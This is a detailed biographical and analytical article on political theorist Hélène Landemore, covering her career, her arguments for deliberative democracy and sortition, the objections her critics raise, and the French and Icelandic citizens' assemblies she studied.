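# Hélène Landemore: her career, her theory of democracy and her work on AI

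## Education and academic career, from Paris to Yale

Hélène Landemore (born 1976) is a French-American political theorist who holds the Damon Wells '58 chair in political science at Yale University. She argues that ordinary citizens, chosen by lot and given time to deliberate, can govern better than elected politicians. Her main books are *Democratic Reason* (2013), *Open Democracy* (2020) and *Politics Without Politicians* (2026). She has observed French citizens' assemblies firsthand and sat on the committee that governed one of them.

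In recent years people who build or study artificial intelligence have started asking for Landemore's advice. Her website lists a fellowship in AI ethics at Oxford and a role in 2023 advising OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that funded experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Someone has to decide how a widely used chatbot handles contested questions, and its users disagree with one another and never elected the company. Landemore has studied since graduate school how a large and divided group can reach decisions that are both sound and legitimate. She is also worried about the technology, and said in an interview with Leiden University, *Cleveringa Professor Landemore* (2025), that society was letting the AI revolution unfold "with almost no control".

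Landemore is highly regarded among democratic theorists, and her ideas are hotly debated. In *Can We Save Democracy?*, the journalist Osita Nwanevu (2026) wrote that few people had worked harder over the past decade to challenge common intuitions about democracy, but argued that her proposals would take power from ordinary voters as surely as from politicians.

### Four terms

Deliberative democracy is the view that laws are legitimate when they result from public reasoning among free and equal citizens. On this view, counting votes is not enough, and a majority has a weaker claim to obedience if it has never had to give the minority its reasons or listen to the minority's.

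Epistemic democracy (from the Greek word for knowledge) is the view that democracy is justified at least partly by its tendency to reach good decisions. Many democrats instead defend equal votes as a matter of fairness, and would do so even if a committee of experts governed better. Epistemic democrats have more to prove, because their claim about good decisions is partly factual and could be false. Landemore holds both views and connects them, since on her account citizens decide better when they reason with one another.

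Sortition is the choice of office-holders or assembly members by lottery. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices this way, and Aristotle thought that elections had something oligarchic about them and that the lot was more democratic. Landemore took up his point in a talk in The Hague, described in Leiden University's *Politics Without Politicians* (2026). She argues that a lottery, unlike an election, gives everyone the same chance of power. Élise Rouméas, a political theorist on the panel that day, answered that an election at least gives every citizen some actual influence, however tiny, while a lottery gives only a chance of it, whose value depends on the odds. For a single body of 150 people drawn from roughly 50 million French adults, the odds are about one in 330,000. More seats, shorter terms and local assemblies all improve them.

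A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. The French call it a citizens' convention, and scholars also call it a "mini-public". The organisers decide which characteristics of the population the sample should match. French organisers weighted theirs by age and locality. Landemore told Washington Monthly (2023) that for an assembly on police brutality she would also want to sample by ethnicity and by the social and economic markers associated with exposure to such violence. Members spend their first sessions with specialists, who are "on tap, not on top", as Landemore told The Connexion (*Power to the (shy) people*).

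These conditions matter to Landemore because populists also appeal to the wisdom of the people. She told Leiden University that she defends collective wisdom only where there is a careful sample, enough time to deliberate and access to experts, whereas a populist leader claims to channel everyone's wisdom through one mind. Most assemblies so far have only advised, but she wants them to be able to make law.

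### Normandy, Paris and the agrégation

Landemore grew up in Normandy and went to Paris to study at the École Normale Supérieure and Sciences Po. Both are grandes écoles, selective institutions separate from the ordinary French universities. The École Normale trains researchers and teachers, while Sciences Po specialises in politics and public affairs and has educated many of France's politicians and senior officials. Landemore now criticises people with an education much like her own, complaining that well-meaning, highly educated Parisians do not understand what a fuel tax does to low-paid workers outside the big cities.

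The next step for a student on this path was the agrégation in philosophy, a national competitive examination for teaching posts. The state fixes the number of places in each subject every year. Candidates sit long written papers, those who pass take oral tests, and a jury ranks them to fill the places, so a candidate can do respectable work and still fail. In her 2026 book, reviewed in Rentoul's *Democracy without division* (2026), Landemore writes that the exam supposedly picks the republic's best teachers but "mostly opens the academic path to research".

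She failed it three times. In the book, this is when she, a high achiever from rural France, can get no further and leaves for America. She told The Connexion that she was a "textbook example" of a student who hid doubts and insecurities behind diplomas.

*Politics Without Politicians* attacks elections for rewarding self-assurance and shutting out the shy. Landemore's own story helps her make that case, because she did everything the French system asked and then failed its most prestigious contest, but one person's exam results are weak evidence about how legislatures work. Rentoul, a British political commentator who opened the book as a sceptic, found her criticism of the "alpha types" that politics produces thoughtful but did not accept her remedy.

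### From one chooser to many

Landemore has lived in the United States for about 25 years, so she arrived around 2001. She earned her doctorate in Harvard's Department of Government, the university's political science department.

Landemore published her first book in French, with a Paris publisher, while she was at Harvard. *Hume: Probabilité et choix raisonnable* ("Probability and Reasonable Choice", 2004) is a historical and philosophical study of David Hume's theory of decision-making, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Hélène Landemore*. Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that reason alone never moves anybody to act. Desires set the ends, and reason works out which actions are likely to serve them. Reason can rely only on past experience, which gives probabilities rather than certainty, so a theory of reasonable choice in Hume's terms is largely a theory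 of how to handle probability.

By 2008 she had also published two articles in English, one on animal rights and the other on rational choice theory, the formal study of how people with consistent preferences would choose, according to *Hélène Landemore*, a short biography from that year on Books and Ideas. Landemore says on her site that she also spent two years at Harvard making short documentaries under the film-maker Ross McElwee.

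Her dissertation turned from individual choice to collective intelligence, the capacity of a group to solve problems better than its members could alone, as a justification of democracy. If many ordinary people, under the right conditions, tend to judge better than a few able ones, then there is a reason besides fairness to favor rule by the many. The argument depends on those conditions, which her critics dispute. *Why do deliberative mini publics work*, Real Democracy Now's notes to a podcast interview, therefore goes too far in crediting her with having demonstrated that the many are more likely to be right.

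Most biographies date Landemore's doctorate to 2008, but *Landemore, Hélène (1976-....)*, her entry in the French academic video archive Canal-U, dates the dissertation to 2007. She probably finished writing in 2007 and received the degree in 2008.

### Working for Jon Elster

In September 2007 Landemore returned to Paris as research assistant to Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist who had taught at the University of Chicago and had been a professor at the Collège de France since 2005. The Collège is a state research institution that offers lectures open to anyone and awards no degrees. Elster had written for decades about when people choose rationally and what goes wrong when they don't. He was also known for insisting that social science should explain by mechanisms, showing step by step how one thing causes another.

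Both interests shaped "Collective Wisdom: Principles and Mechanisms", the conference the two of them organised at the Collège on 22 and 23 May 2008. Anyone who calls a crowd wise has to explain how separate judgments, many of them poor, add up to a good one. One explanation is averaging, in which the errors of people who guess too high cancel those of people who guess too low, without any discussion. Another is discussion itself, in which a participant can supply a missing fact or expose a bad inference before the group decides. The difference matters to a deliberative democrat because averaging alone would justify polls and votes but give citizens no reason to meet.

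Landemore's talk at the conference was called "Democratic Reason: The Mechanisms of Collective Intelligence in Politics". She reused "Democratic Reason" in the title of her 2013 book, which grew out of her dissertation. She and Elster also edited a book from the conference, *Collective Wisdom: Principles and Mechanisms*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2012. In December 2008, they organised a second Paris conference, on masks and veils in civil wars.

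Landemore began a postdoctoral fellowship at Brown University in September 2008 and held another at MIT, according to her biography at The Portobello Bookshop. Between June 2008 and June 2009 she also advised the founders of Decisionsfutures, an offshoot of Newsfutures. Newsfutures ran prediction markets, a commercial use of collective wisdom in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts by averaging their judgments.

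### Yale

Landemore joined Yale in 2009 as an assistant professor, the entry-level professorial rank in the United States. She organised conferences there, including "Epistemic Democracy in Practice" in October 2011, a joint Oslo-Yale meeting with Susan Stokes and Bjørn Erik Rasch. In 2013 she won an award from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal funding body, for a lecture course called "How do we choose, and choose well".

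Landemore was already an associate professor when she began the book that became *Open Democracy*. FFMS's *Hélène Landemore*, a biography from that period, gives the book's provisional title as "After Representation". The manuscript had its final title by the spring of 2017, when she took it to workshops at Yale and Stanford. She was still an associate professor when the book appeared, according to the introduction to her interview in Missions Publiques' *We must expect more from our ideal of democracy*. By February 2023 she was a full professor. Her site was using the Damon Wells '58 title before *Politics Without Politicians* came out in February 2026, and that April Stanford University's *Hélène Landemore* (2026) also introduced her as Yale's director of graduate studies in political science.

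Landemore has continued her career in the United States, though not entirely by choice. When The Connexion asked whether she could have developed her ideas in France, she said no, because France discourages risk. She added that all her attempts to return had failed, and wondered why no French publisher had ever translated her books.

Landemore won her first major honour for *Democratic Reason*, the 2015 David and Elaine Spitz Prize, which goes to the best book in liberal or democratic theory published two years earlier. The book also won a best-book award from the American Political Science Association's Ideas, Knowledge, and Politics section. Landemore co-founded that section and has been its president since 2014, so the Spitz Prize is better evidence of what the wider field thought.

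In April 2024 she gave the Tanner Lecture on human values at Michigan, titled "Truth and Love in Politics". In the abstract, University of Michigan's *Truth and Love in Politics* (2024), she begins by disagreeing with Hannah Arendt and John Rawls, who in her reading wanted to keep truth out of political vocabulary as too dangerous and intolerant. Landemore had already argued that people who deliberate as equals must aim at truth, even if that truth is plural and changes somewhat with the community that seeks it. The lecture added love as a second requirement. In the two French conventions she had observed, on climate and on end-of-life issues, she saw the members form a strong civic bond, and they themselves spoke of love. She credits this bond with carrying the groups through deep disagreements and with bringing in minorities whom simple majority rule would have left out.

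The claim is unusual for a political scientist, and the evidence for it is thin so far. Landemore bases it on her own observation of two assemblies, one of which she helped to govern, and she did not compare them with assemblies where the bond failed to form. Members could also have grown fond of each other because the deliberation was going well, rather than the other way around.

Leiden University gave her its Cleveringa chair in 2025. The chair commemorates Rudolph Cleveringa, the law professor who publicly protested in November 1940 when the German occupiers dismissed his Jewish colleague Eduard Meijers. Leiden professor Bastiaan Rijpkema mentioned the growing concern about the power of tech companies when explaining the choice, according to the university's *Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore appointed new Cleveringa Professor* (2025). In her lecture on 26 November, she set out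 three models of democracy (Leiden University, *From citizen-consumers to citizen legislators*, 2025). In the market, citizens are consumers of what politicians offer; in the forum, they discuss policy with one another; and in the jury, the model she prefers, they make the decisions themselves.

At Yale, Landemore has tried to build a field of research around citizens' assemblies. She founded a programme on them at the university's Institution for Social and Policy Studies, and a conference series called "Governing X". In early 2024 the series held a double meeting on the two halves of her current work. According to Landemore's *Governing X Conference Series*, "Governing Citizens' Assemblies" came first, funded largely by Yale, and was followed by "Governing (with) AI", on how assemblies might use AI, with support from Schmidt Futures. In 2026 she was also preparing an assembly of 100 Connecticut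 residents, selected by lottery, to consider the state's property tax.

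## The argument of her books

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore makes a strong version of the epistemic case for democracy. She argues that the many are likely to rule better than any few, including "a council of experts or a benevolent dictator". *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) quotes this phrase from the book.

In her model of democracy, citizens first deliberate on equal terms, with nobody excluded. The more people take part, the more perspectives they bring to the problem. They then vote, and majority rule combines their separate judgements so that many individual errors cancel out. An elite could also deliberate and vote, but a small group of similar people has fewer perspectives to pool and fewer errors that offset each other. Other things being equal, the many should therefore make better decisions than an elite.

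### Deliberation and the Hong-Page theorem

In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, a 2012 article for the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Landemore illustrates the first step with three French deputies choosing a city for a pilot programme. The first proposes Marseille, which would score 7 out of 10 as a site. The second prefers Paris, an 8. The third objects that Paris is expensive and suggests a smaller city, Grenoble, a 9. That reminds the first deputy of Caen, a 10. All three knew of Caen, but none thought of it at first, and three deputies who thought alike might never have considered it.

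She takes the general result from the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who published it in 2004. According to their "diversity trumps ability" theorem, a randomly selected group of problem solvers will, under certain conditions, outperform a group of the best individual solvers. Landemore lists four conditions:

- The problem is hard enough that no single solver always finds the best answer.
- All the solvers are reasonably competent.
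- They think so differently that the best answer is the only one that none of them can improve.
- The pool of solvers is large, and the group drawn from it has more than a handful of members.

In the mathematical model, a solver is a rule φ that takes any proposal x and returns one at least as good, so that V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), where V(x) is the value of proposal x. The solvers take turns, each improving the proposal as far as possible before passing it on, and the group stops when no member can improve it further.

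In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) gives an example with four solutions, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The best solver can get from the first to the second and from the third to the fourth, but cannot improve on the second. A weaker solver can only get from the second to the third. Starting from the worst solution, the two together reach 1, while the best solver alone, or even a hundred copies of it, would stop at 1/2.

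In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem contains little more than the reasoning in the following example. Six different solvers are each assigned one face of a die. If the die is rolled fifty times, each solver will almost certainly be picked at least once, so the "random" group contains everybody and, by assumption, always finds the best answer. If it is rolled 10,000 times, the best solver will almost certainly come up more than fifty times, so the "fifty best" are fifty copies of one solver who, by assumption, sometimes fails. The theorem does not compare a random group with a team of experts who differ from one another.

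Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which ten algorithms picked at random from a pool of 6,840 beat the ten best algorithms at finding the highest of 2,000 values. Thompson reproduced the result but found that groups built for maximum diversity did worse than the median random group. She concluded that randomness explained the random groups' success. This counts against Page's interpretation but less clearly against Landemore's argument, since she wants to pick people at random, though a search through a list of numbers is poor evidence about parliaments either way.

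Thompson was writing about hiring and universities. Romaniega applied the same criticism to Landemore, who had told audiences that a random group of people who think differently does better than "a bunch of Einsteins". The theorem gives that result only because it assumes that a group of Einsteins performs exactly like one Einstein. Romaniega adds that the theorem's assumptions guarantee that the diverse group unanimously agrees on the right answer, whereas Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely produces unanimity.

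In a public debate that Romaniega quotes, Landemore answers the charge of triviality by saying that the conclusion is not intuitive, because people firmly believe that experts know best. She suspects that critics call such results trivial when they support democracy and brilliant when they count against it, as Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem on voting does. She also says that her argument can serve as a benchmark for judging democracies even if it fails to explain how they work. None of these replies fixes the proof. A result can follow almost directly from its assumptions even if it surprises people.

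The weaker claim that a team whose members get stuck in different places can beat its best member still holds. Landemore's example from New Haven fits it well. Residents of the Wooster Square neighbourhood wanted to stop muggings on a bridge. The police tried a patrol car, which worked only while it was there. Somebody then suggested lights. A city technician ruled out electric ones because of a high-voltage line, so somebody else suggested solar lamps. When the city's accountant said there was no money, another participant proposed using federal stimulus funds. The lamps went up, and by November 2010 Landemore knew of no further muggings there. But the technician and the accountant were experts, and they mattered as much as the amateurs. The case supports mixed teams, but it doesn't show whether a random group would beat a well-mixed panel of specialists.

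Hong and Page also assume that solvers recognise a better solution once somebody proposes it. Benson argues in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* that this "oracle assumption" underestimates how complex political problems are. Landemore defends the assumption by citing a well-known logic puzzle. About 90% of people get it wrong on their own, but about 95% accept the right answer once somebody explains it. However, the answer to a logic puzzle can be proved, while it may take twenty years to find out whether a pension reform worked.

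### Majority rule and the errors of voters

The model includes a vote because people still disagree after they deliberate. One of the results Landemore uses here is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 101 such people will be right about 98% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time.

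Another result comes from Page and concerns numerical predictions:

squared error of the group's average = average individual squared error − diversity of the guesses

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose the true value is 18 and three people guess 10, 20 and 30, giving a mean of 20.

| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
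| 10 | 64 | 100 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 144 | 100 |
| Average | 70.67 | 66.67 |

The group's squared error is (20 − 18)² = 4, which is 70.67 minus 66.67. The same relation holds for any set of guesses. Each guess's error is its difference from the mean plus the mean's difference from the truth. When you square and average these sums, the cross terms vanish because the differences from the mean add up to zero. So the squared error of the group's average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The group can still do worse than its best member, and here it only ties with the person who guessed 20.

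Landemore concluded that one more unit of diversity reduces the group's error as much as one more unit of average ability. Romaniega points out that this is a mistake, because the two terms do not change independently. If the guess of 30 is changed to 42, diversity rises to 178.67, but average individual error rises to 214.67, and the group's error rises from 4 to 36. Averaging also does little when everybody errs in the same direction. For example, guesses of 28, 30 and 32 give the group a squared error of 144.

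Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, argues that citizens make systematic errors about politics, that these errors do not cancel out however many people vote, and that Landemore's argument therefore fails. He has defended epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more, for instance by giving their votes more weight. Brennan and Landemore set out their disagreement at length in a joint book, *Debating Democracy* (2022).

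Landemore doubts the evidence that voters are incompetent, since it often comes from factual quizzes that test what journalists and policy analysts need to know. She argues that nobody has shown that people who fail these quizzes make worse political choices. She also argues that deliberation filters out bad reasoning, so one more uninformed voice will at worst delay the outcome. Finally, she argues that because nobody can foresee which problems a country will face, an epistocracy will sooner or later need the people it has excluded.

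The reply about quizzes deals with ignorance better than with shared bias, which was Brennan's main point. Romaniega responds to the argument from uncertainty that if we cannot tell in advance whose ideas will help, we cannot tell whose will mislead either. Landemore's case therefore depends mostly on the claim that deliberation filters out errors, which experiments can test but a theorem cannot settle. Brennan seems to accept part of it. According to Landemore's closing response in their book, he would let randomly selected citizens design the questionnaires that determine how much each vote counts.

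### From including everyone to drawing lots

Landemore's claim about filtering suits a small assembly better than a national electorate, because an assembly member has real influence and time to learn, while a voter among millions has little reason to study the issues. The 2013 *Synthese* article takes her argument toward such assemblies.

She reasons that if diversity matters more than individual ability, and including more people usually adds diversity, then larger groups should be smarter, an idea she calls "Numbers Trumps Ability". But past a certain size deliberation becomes chaotic, so a country needs a smaller body to deliberate for it, chosen in a way that preserves the diversity. Elections do this badly, she argues, because candidates tend to resemble each other in wealth, education and personality. A lottery brings in people of only average ability, but it reproduces the cognitive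 diversity of the whole population. The argument assumes that the average citizen is competent enough to take part.

Although Landemore values diversity, she argues against deliberately over-representing unusual thinkers, because nobody knows which kind of thinking the assembly will need. Filling it with economists from rival schools might help in a recession, but they could all think alike about the problems of poor single mothers. She also considers the risk that a lottery could give an extremist group a majority. If a quarter of the population were white supremacists and a lottery filled 50 seats every four years, their chance of winning a majority in any one draw would be 0.0038%, and the cumulative risk would take 1,060 years to reach 1%. She still suggests safeguards against a bad draw, such as a second chamber chosen in some other way.

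Hong and Page also assume that everybody wants the same thing, which is a harder problem. Joshua Cohen, a political philosopher, later objected in a symposium on *Open Democracy* that the theorem assumes away the disagreements that deliberation is supposed to handle. Landemore had accepted in 2012 that some conflicts cannot be turned into shared problems, though she thought that many can. For example, two people in a library who quarrel over whether to open the window may discover that one wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught, and agree to open a window in the next room. Where no such solution exists, her argument gives no reason to expect that a more diverse assembly will decide better.

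### Open Democracy

In 2012 Landemore said she had no space to discuss whether an unelected assembly could be legitimate, a question she takes up in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that even free and fair elections violate political equality. Voters choose people who stand out, who tend to be wealthy, well connected, eloquent or unusually confident. Even if everyone has an equal vote, ordinary people have little chance of holding power, and in particular of setting the agenda.

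Her alternative rests on five principles:

- Participation rights: citizens can do more than vote, for example by putting proposals on the agenda or triggering a referendum.
- Deliberation: laws come out of a public exchange of reasons among equals.
- Majority rule: when deliberation ends without agreement, the larger number decides and no minority has a standing veto.
- Democratic representation: everyone has an equal opportunity to become a representative.
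- Transparency: the public can see what its institutions are doing.

Landemore keeps representation because millions of people cannot all deliberate together. The two kinds that pass her test of equal access are selection by lottery and self-selection, in which anyone who wants to take part can do so, as at a neighbourhood budget meeting or on an online platform. She gives the lottery priority because people who choose to take part are rarely typical of the public. The central institution in her system is the "open mini-public", a large assembly chosen by lot that can legislate on any subject, takes proposals from the public online and sends central issues to a referendum.

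*Open Democracy* answers the objection that amateurs cannot run a complicated modern state by arguing that experts will advise the amateurs, whose diversity makes up for their inexperience. Equality by Lot, a blog about sortition, complained in 2021 that the book gives the first answer a single paragraph and the second several pages. So although the book makes a new argument from equality, its defence of the assembly's competence still relies on the argument from diversity.

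In the symposium, the political scientist Christopher Achen questioned whether lotteries produce a representative sample. In Canada and the Netherlands, more than 90% of the people invited to citizens' assemblies declined, and the well-educated got more than double their proportionate share of the seats. Landemore replied that quotas, payment and childcare correct much of the imbalance, and that elected parliaments are far less representative. Her comparison with parliaments is strong, but quotas can balance an assembly only by visible traits such as age and education, and she had argued in 2012 that such categories are crude guides to how people think.

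Cohen asked Landemore whether she meant open democracy to replace elected government or to supplement it. She answered that in theory she meant it as a replacement, though she expected most Western countries to end up with a mixture. She said she would be "fine with an elected executive" as long as it answered to a legislature chosen by lot.

### Politics Without Politicians

Landemore goes further in *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), her first book on this subject for general readers, and proposes doing away with elected politicians. Citizens chosen by lot would make the laws, each serving a single short term, and the whole population would vote in referendums. She told Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation Landemore helps to advise, that she had resisted this conclusion for a decade or more. She now believes that the founders of modern electoral government created a "legitimate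 oligarchy", in which the people consent to elite rule without sharing power.

In the same interview, Landemore also said that a group gains the benefits of collective intelligence only after it has formed the civic bond she described in her Tanner Lecture. This adds a condition to the theory of *Democratic Reason*. The problem solvers in Hong and Page's model need no such bond because they accept any improvement. If Landemore is right about real assemblies, putting diverse people in a room is not enough, and how long they spend together and how the organisers treat them may matter as much as who they are.

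Rentoul thought Landemore's replies to critics in the book were too brief on whether people would accept the authority of members picked by chance, whether they would feel more excluded without a vote, and whether good government needs leaders. On leadership, Landemore objects that electing one powerful person encourages inflated egos and personality cults, and points to Switzerland, where hardly anyone can name the seven members of the governing council. Rentoul notes that Switzerland's elected parliament chooses that council. Landemore gave Chwalisz a better example, the Michigan commission of 13 ordinary voters that drew the state's new, legally binding electoral maps in 2021. It shows that citizens can exercise binding power over one well-defined task while elected politicians do the much bigger job of running everything else.

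Nwanevu, who thinks the scheme would disempower ordinary citizens too, calls it an attempt to rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". The scheme would replace a vote with a chance of a seat, the trade that Rouméas questioned in The Hague. Peter Stone, a political theorist who studies lotteries, had made a similar complaint about *Open Democracy*, writing that it left the people no way to act as a body. Landemore rejected that reading in her reply to the Mansbridge symposium, saying that citizens would be able to start referendums themselves and that the system needs such mass votes to be legitimate. She was less sure how often they should happen. That leaves a large gap in the answer to Nwanevu, because between referendums most people would have no formal say over who governs them.

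Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, makes a different objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that an assembly with binding power asks everyone else to defer to it blindly. The members may resemble the public when they arrive, but the evidence and arguments they hear change their minds, as they are meant to. By the end they may no longer think like the people they represent, who have not heard the arguments but have to accept the result. Lafont thinks citizens have to persuade one another instead, however long it takes.

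Part of Landemore's answer is again the referendum, which lets everyone else decide. She also argues that the public's views are close to the assemblies'. She told Chwalisz that majorities of the French public supported 13 of the 14 main proposals from the climate convention, and that Irish voters had broadly followed their assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage. In such cases people give up little by deferring to an assembly, because they already agree with it.

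Lafont worries about the cases where they don't, and Landemore may soon have one in Connecticut. The assembly on property tax there will consider whether towns should share revenue, and she expects its members to develop a solidarity across town lines that, as she told Chwalisz, cannot appear "out of thin air" outside the assembly. A referendum could then reject what the members had come to support, unless the whole state could deliberate too, which she hopes AI might help with. Making the assembly's decision binding would avoid that, but it would require the rest of the state to defer to the members, which is what Lafont objects to.

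## Citizens' assemblies in Iceland and France

Landemore has studied four large experiments in citizen participation, becoming more involved over time. She wrote about Iceland's constitutional reform from outside, observed France's Great National Debate, followed the French climate convention as a researcher, and then helped govern the French convention on the end of life.

### Iceland's constitution

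After the 2008 financial crisis nearly bankrupted Iceland and discredited its politicians, the country tried between 2010 and 2013 to write a new constitution without them. A National Forum of 950 people, chosen more or less at random, met for a day and listed the values they wanted in the text. Voters then elected 25 drafters from a field of 522 that excluded professional politicians. The drafters, who included a farmer, a pastor and a student, posted 12 successive drafts online and received about 3,600 comments, as Landemore recounts in *The Icelandic experience challenges the view that constitutional process must be exclusionary* (2014). A suggestion on Facebook led to an article guaranteeing internet access.

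In an October 2012 referendum, two-thirds of voters accepted the draft as the basis for a constitution. The result did not bind parliament, and the bill stalled there the following spring. Landemore thinks the process required one approval too many, because both the sitting parliament and the next one had to pass the text. She thinks revising a few key articles might have been wiser. She also faults the drafters for seeing themselves as outsiders fighting an elite. That stance may have worked just after the crisis, but it later damaged their legitimacy.

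Her former employer Jon Elster held that constitution-making should be shaped like an hourglass, with wide public consultation before and after the drafting, but only a few people writing the text behind closed doors. Landemore thinks Iceland showed that the drafting can be open too. She made this case in *Inclusive Constitution-Making* (2015) and returned to it in *Let the People In! Lessons from a Modern Viking Saga*, a chapter of *Open Democracy*. There she traces many of the book's ideas to Iceland and argues that the process produced a good text even though it never became law.

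The blog Equality by Lot found this much too optimistic. It called the process "a dud" and pointed out that a one-off exercise in phrasing constitutional articles is a poor template for a policymaking body. Iceland is also weak evidence for sortition in particular, since a lottery filled only the one-day forum and the drafters were elected. Landemore herself asked in 2014 why the drafters were 25 elected members and not, for example, a hundred people picked at random.

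### The Great National Debate

In late 2018 the Yellow Vests, a protest movement that began over a rise in fuel tax, caused a crisis in France. President Emmanuel Macron responded with the Great National Debate, two months of public discussion in early 2019 about taxes, public services, the ecological transition and democracy. Landemore's later paper *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* uses the debate as its main example and gives figures for it.

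| Channel | Scale | How people got in |
|---|---|---|
| Local meetings | About 10,000, with some 500,000 people | Anyone could come |
| Government website | 1.9 million contributions, from 500,000 to 1.5 million people | Anyone could post |
| Grievance books | 18,847, in more than 16,000 municipalities | Anyone could write |
| Regional and youth assemblies | 21, with about 1,400 people | By lottery |

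She conservatively estimates that 1.5% of the population took part, or about a million of France's 67 million people. This fits the attendance at the meetings plus the low end of her range for the website, if few people did both.

Landemore concludes that this was too little to count as mass deliberation, and that most of it was not really deliberation. The website let people post their views but not answer one another. The local meetings did involve discussion, but attendees were disproportionately retired, male and sympathetic to Macron, while the working-class people from the outskirts of towns who had started the Yellow Vests largely stayed away. The meetings had no facilitators, and their chairs had usually appointed themselves. Landemore observed that the usual hierarchies of age, gender and race went unchecked. She gives the debate some credit for the conversations it provoked elsewhere,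 including a rival "True Debate" that drew about 45,000 participants.

She blames part of this on politics. By her account, the government sidelined the national body for public debate, which had proposed a more coherent design, in favour of the "more pliable" Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE). The CESE is an advisory assembly that represents organised civil society, such as trade unions, employers and associations.

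Landemore thought the assemblies drawn by lot, which deliberated for about a day and a half, were the most promising part. She was struck that 12 of the 18 independently called for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. One of the organisers told her that this had apparently persuaded Macron to call a citizens' convention on climate.

Landemore uses the agreement among the assemblies to answer Dominique Schnapper, a French sociologist who objects that deliberation is too sensitive to chance. Schnapper argues that even an identical group would reach a different result if somebody else spoke first and tilted the agenda. If Schnapper is right, we can learn little from an assembly's conclusions about what the public would think after deliberating. The best test would be to run several assemblies drawn from the same population in parallel and compare the results, but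 Landemore knows of no such test. The French assemblies came closest, though each drew on a different region or group.

The regional assemblies were also not fully independent, because organisers opened them with an hour-long presentation of the national debate's provisional results. Landemore doubts that the presentation had much influence, but it could have pushed them all in the same direction. A third of the 18 assemblies did not make the recommendation. The agreement among the rest counts somewhat against Schnapper, but because the proposal was so general, it doesn't show that separate assemblies would write the same law.

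### The Citizens' Convention for Climate

The climate convention brought together 150 people chosen by lot and asked them how France could cut its carbon emissions by 40% by 2030. They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals, according to *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021). Landemore told Washington Monthly that the biggest was compulsory renovation of public and private housing to save energy, paid for mostly by people who could afford it.

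Macron had promised to send the proposals directly to a referendum, to parliament or into regulation. He later accepted 146 of them, but the climate law that parliament passed in July 2021 weakened many. Courant, another researcher who studied the convention, calls it a cautionary tale about a state making a promise it cannot keep. Landemore largely agrees. She told Democracy Technologies that Macron had promised too much and that the constitution did not allow him to make such a commitment.

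Landemore's chief evidence that the convention's views stayed close to the public's is a poll showing public support for 13 of its 14 main proposals. The majorities were smaller than those inside the convention, and the draft of her AI paper leaves the reference to the poll blank. However, Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues' *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022), a joint paper by the convention's observers that Landemore also signed, reports in its abstract that the convention failed to generate significant support among the broader public. The abstract also says that the organisers' considerable input did not impair the members' freedom of choice.

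Both findings could be true, since people may approve of a proposal when a pollster reads it to them but not care enough to protest when parliament weakens it. For an assembly with no power of its own, the public's willingness to protest matters more than its approval in polls. The observers concluded that governments need to make firmer commitments about what happens to an assembly's proposals.

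### The Convention on the End of Life

Since 2016, French doctors had been able to sedate some dying patients continuously until death, but the law did not allow assisted suicide, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, or euthanasia, in which someone else administers it. During his re-election campaign, Macron promised to open a debate on the subject, and in September 2022 his government asked CESE to organise a citizens' convention. A law passed after the climate convention had given the council a formal role in consulting citizens.

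This time Landemore sat on the governance committee, whose 14 members included six CESE employees, several outside experts and two former members of the climate convention. Washington Monthly reported that Macron appointed her, but by her own account CESE's leadership set up the committee. According to the council's biography of her, she also helped design participatory processes in Finland and France. In Finland, she had worked on an experiment that invited the public to contribute online to a law on off-road traffic.

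The fullest account of the convention is Ehsassi and Landemore's *Learnings from the French Citizens' Convention on the End of Life* (2023). Marjan Ehsassi, a researcher at the Berggruen Institute, was one of four guarantors whom CESE appointed to protect the quality and fairness of the deliberation. Both authors helped to run the convention they assess, which they disclose in a footnote.

#### Selection and work

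The organisers recruited members by calling randomly generated mobile numbers, then balanced the sample by gender, age, region, education, profession and type of locality. Some organisers also wanted to balance it by religion and attitudes, but they decided against it because such questions are sensitive in France. So nobody could be sure at the start that the convention had the right share of believers or of opponents of assisted dying. Earlier polls had found more than 80% of the public in favour of liberalising the law, slightly more than in the convention's final vote, which suggests that the convention did not badly under-represent opponents.

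The convention met in Paris for nine three-day weekends from December 2022 to April 2023. It began with 185 members, and only one dropped out, after the first session, because of a new job. Some sources therefore give the number of members as 184. Members received a stipend, and the organisers covered travel, accommodation, food and childcare. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Citizens' Convention in France 2022–2023* puts the total cost at about five million euros, or roughly €27,000 per member.

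The first three weekends were for learning, the next three for deliberation and the last three for drafting a common report. The members heard more than 60 speakers, including doctors, philosophers, patients and religious representatives, according to CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026). They began with palliative care, on which they mostly agreed, and took up assisted dying once they had learned to work together. Ehsassi and Landemore credit this order with building the trust that kept the later arguments civil.

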